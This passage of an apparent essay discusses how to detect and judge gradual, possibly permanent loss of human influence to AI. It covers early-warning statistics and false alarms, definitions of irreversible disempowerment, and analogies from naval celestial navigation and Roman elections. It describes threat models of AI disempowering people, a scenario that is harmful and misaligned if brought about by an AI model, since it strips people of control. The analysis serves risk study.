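Slow recovery is visible in ordinary data. Suppose random events move a measure of public trust up or down by about one point each month. If half of each disturbance remains a month later, trust typically strays about 1.2 points from its usual level. If 90% remains, it strays about 2.3 points, and each month's figure is much more like the one before. Researchers therefore look for measurements that vary more (higher variance) and more closely resemble the ones before them (higher autocorrelation).

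These signals do appear in data about people. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found signs of slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. How useful these signs are depends on how often they also appear in students who stay. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students will drop out, and the signal appears in 88 of them and in 20% of the other 900. It would flag 268 students, and about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The share of false alarms could be much higher for the collapse of a society, which is far rarer than dropping out.

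Early warning signals have a mixed record in other fields. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning before honey bee colonies collapsed. It cites a study of signals that falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice and another of how analysts can miss such signals in the prices of two major currency pairs.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that a signal can also stay hidden until a system is very close to its tipping point if researchers measure a part that stays stable while another part is losing stability. In the toy model, if a scandal damages information alone, the gap between information and the other two areas closes at a rate of r + c. As c rises, this gap closes faster, even though losses shared by all three areas take longer to repair. A researcher who tracked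 only the gap would conclude that the society was becoming more resilient.

The usual early warning methods need a long series of measurements, taken while conditions change slowly. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) calls this requirement demanding in practice, and it is even harder to meet with AI, which changes quickly. A yearly survey of trust that began in 2015 would have only twelve results by 2026, far too few to show that recovery was slowing. Market prices are available every second, but there is no comparable data for human agency or shared information.

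Researchers could get better data by measuring the response to similar small shocks in the same way every year. Exchanges could record how long prices take to return to normal after a false report. Survey researchers could track how many weeks people keep believing a story after a correction, and hospitals could record how staff perform each time their AI tools fail. The network of monitors that Kasirzadeh proposes could collect these figures. Researchers could also compare many towns or banks at one moment instead of following a few over time, but towns and banks also differ for unrelated reasons, which makes a real warning harder to detect.

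### When a loss is irreversible

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. People who depend heavily on AI may still be able to stop using it, so even extensive delegation does not count if people can withdraw it.

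A city that lets AI allocate its housing, for example, can take the job back if the council has the right to cancel the contract, the records are readable and somebody knows how to do the work. If the last trained official has retired, the council keeps its formal authority but loses much of its influence, because it couldn't house anyone right after cancelling. The council can still reverse this if it can hire an official from another city, but not if every city has made the same choice and nobody is left who could teach the job.

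Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent. To prove that, researchers would have to explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed. This is hard to do, and Kulveit and colleagues only outline such an explanation.

The total risk of permanent loss is the probability of a catastrophe times the probability that it causes permanent loss, plus the probability of permanent loss without a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of causing permanent loss. That contributes 2%. If people also have a 3% chance of permanently losing their influence without a catastrophe, the total is 5%. A government that prevented every catastrophe would still face the 3%, which is more than half of the total. Kasirzadeh is concerned with permanent loss caused by a catastrophe, and Kulveit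 with permanent loss that happens without one.

Removing the cause of a loss may not reverse it. In Acemoglu's model of knowledge collapse, the temporary moratorium on AI agents that the MIT Stone Center describes could work only if enough public knowledge remained when the moratorium started.

### Navigation by the stars and Roman elections

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made the method seem unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. The gap was shorter than a naval career, so some serving officers still remembered the method. Merchant officers had also kept learning it because their licences required it, and publishers still printed the tables of star positions. By the definition above, the loss of this skill was always reversible, because the Navy had teachers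 and books and its leaders could order the course to start again.

Roman citizens lost the power to choose their rulers and did not get it back. Under the Republic they had elected the consuls, though the voting system favoured the rich. Augustus kept the elections but influenced who could win. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved the real choice to the Senate, though consuls continued to take office every year. The historian Tacitus writes that the people complained about this only in idle talk.

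Romans had a chance to reverse this in AD 41, after officers of the imperial guard killed the emperor Caligula and senators discussed restoring the Republic. But the guard made Claudius emperor, and he rewarded the soldiers with a large payment. According to the historian Josephus, many ordinary Romans also preferred an emperor, because emperors protected them from the senators. Popular elections never regained their importance in the remaining four centuries of the western empire.

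The Navy's leaders wanted the lost skill back. The emperors could have restored free elections, but they would have lost power by doing so. This suggests that lost influence is harder to recover than lost skill, even when everyone still knows how to vote. Park and colleagues' equation for relearning can't capture this difficulty because it doesn't include anyone who benefits from other people's dependence.

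Even the Romans' loss of the vote was not permanent, but recovery came long after the empire had fallen and drew on ideas and institutions that had developed elsewhere. If AI replaced people in every country at once, there might be no other country to learn from, and no group like the merchant officers who had kept the skill that the Navy gave up.
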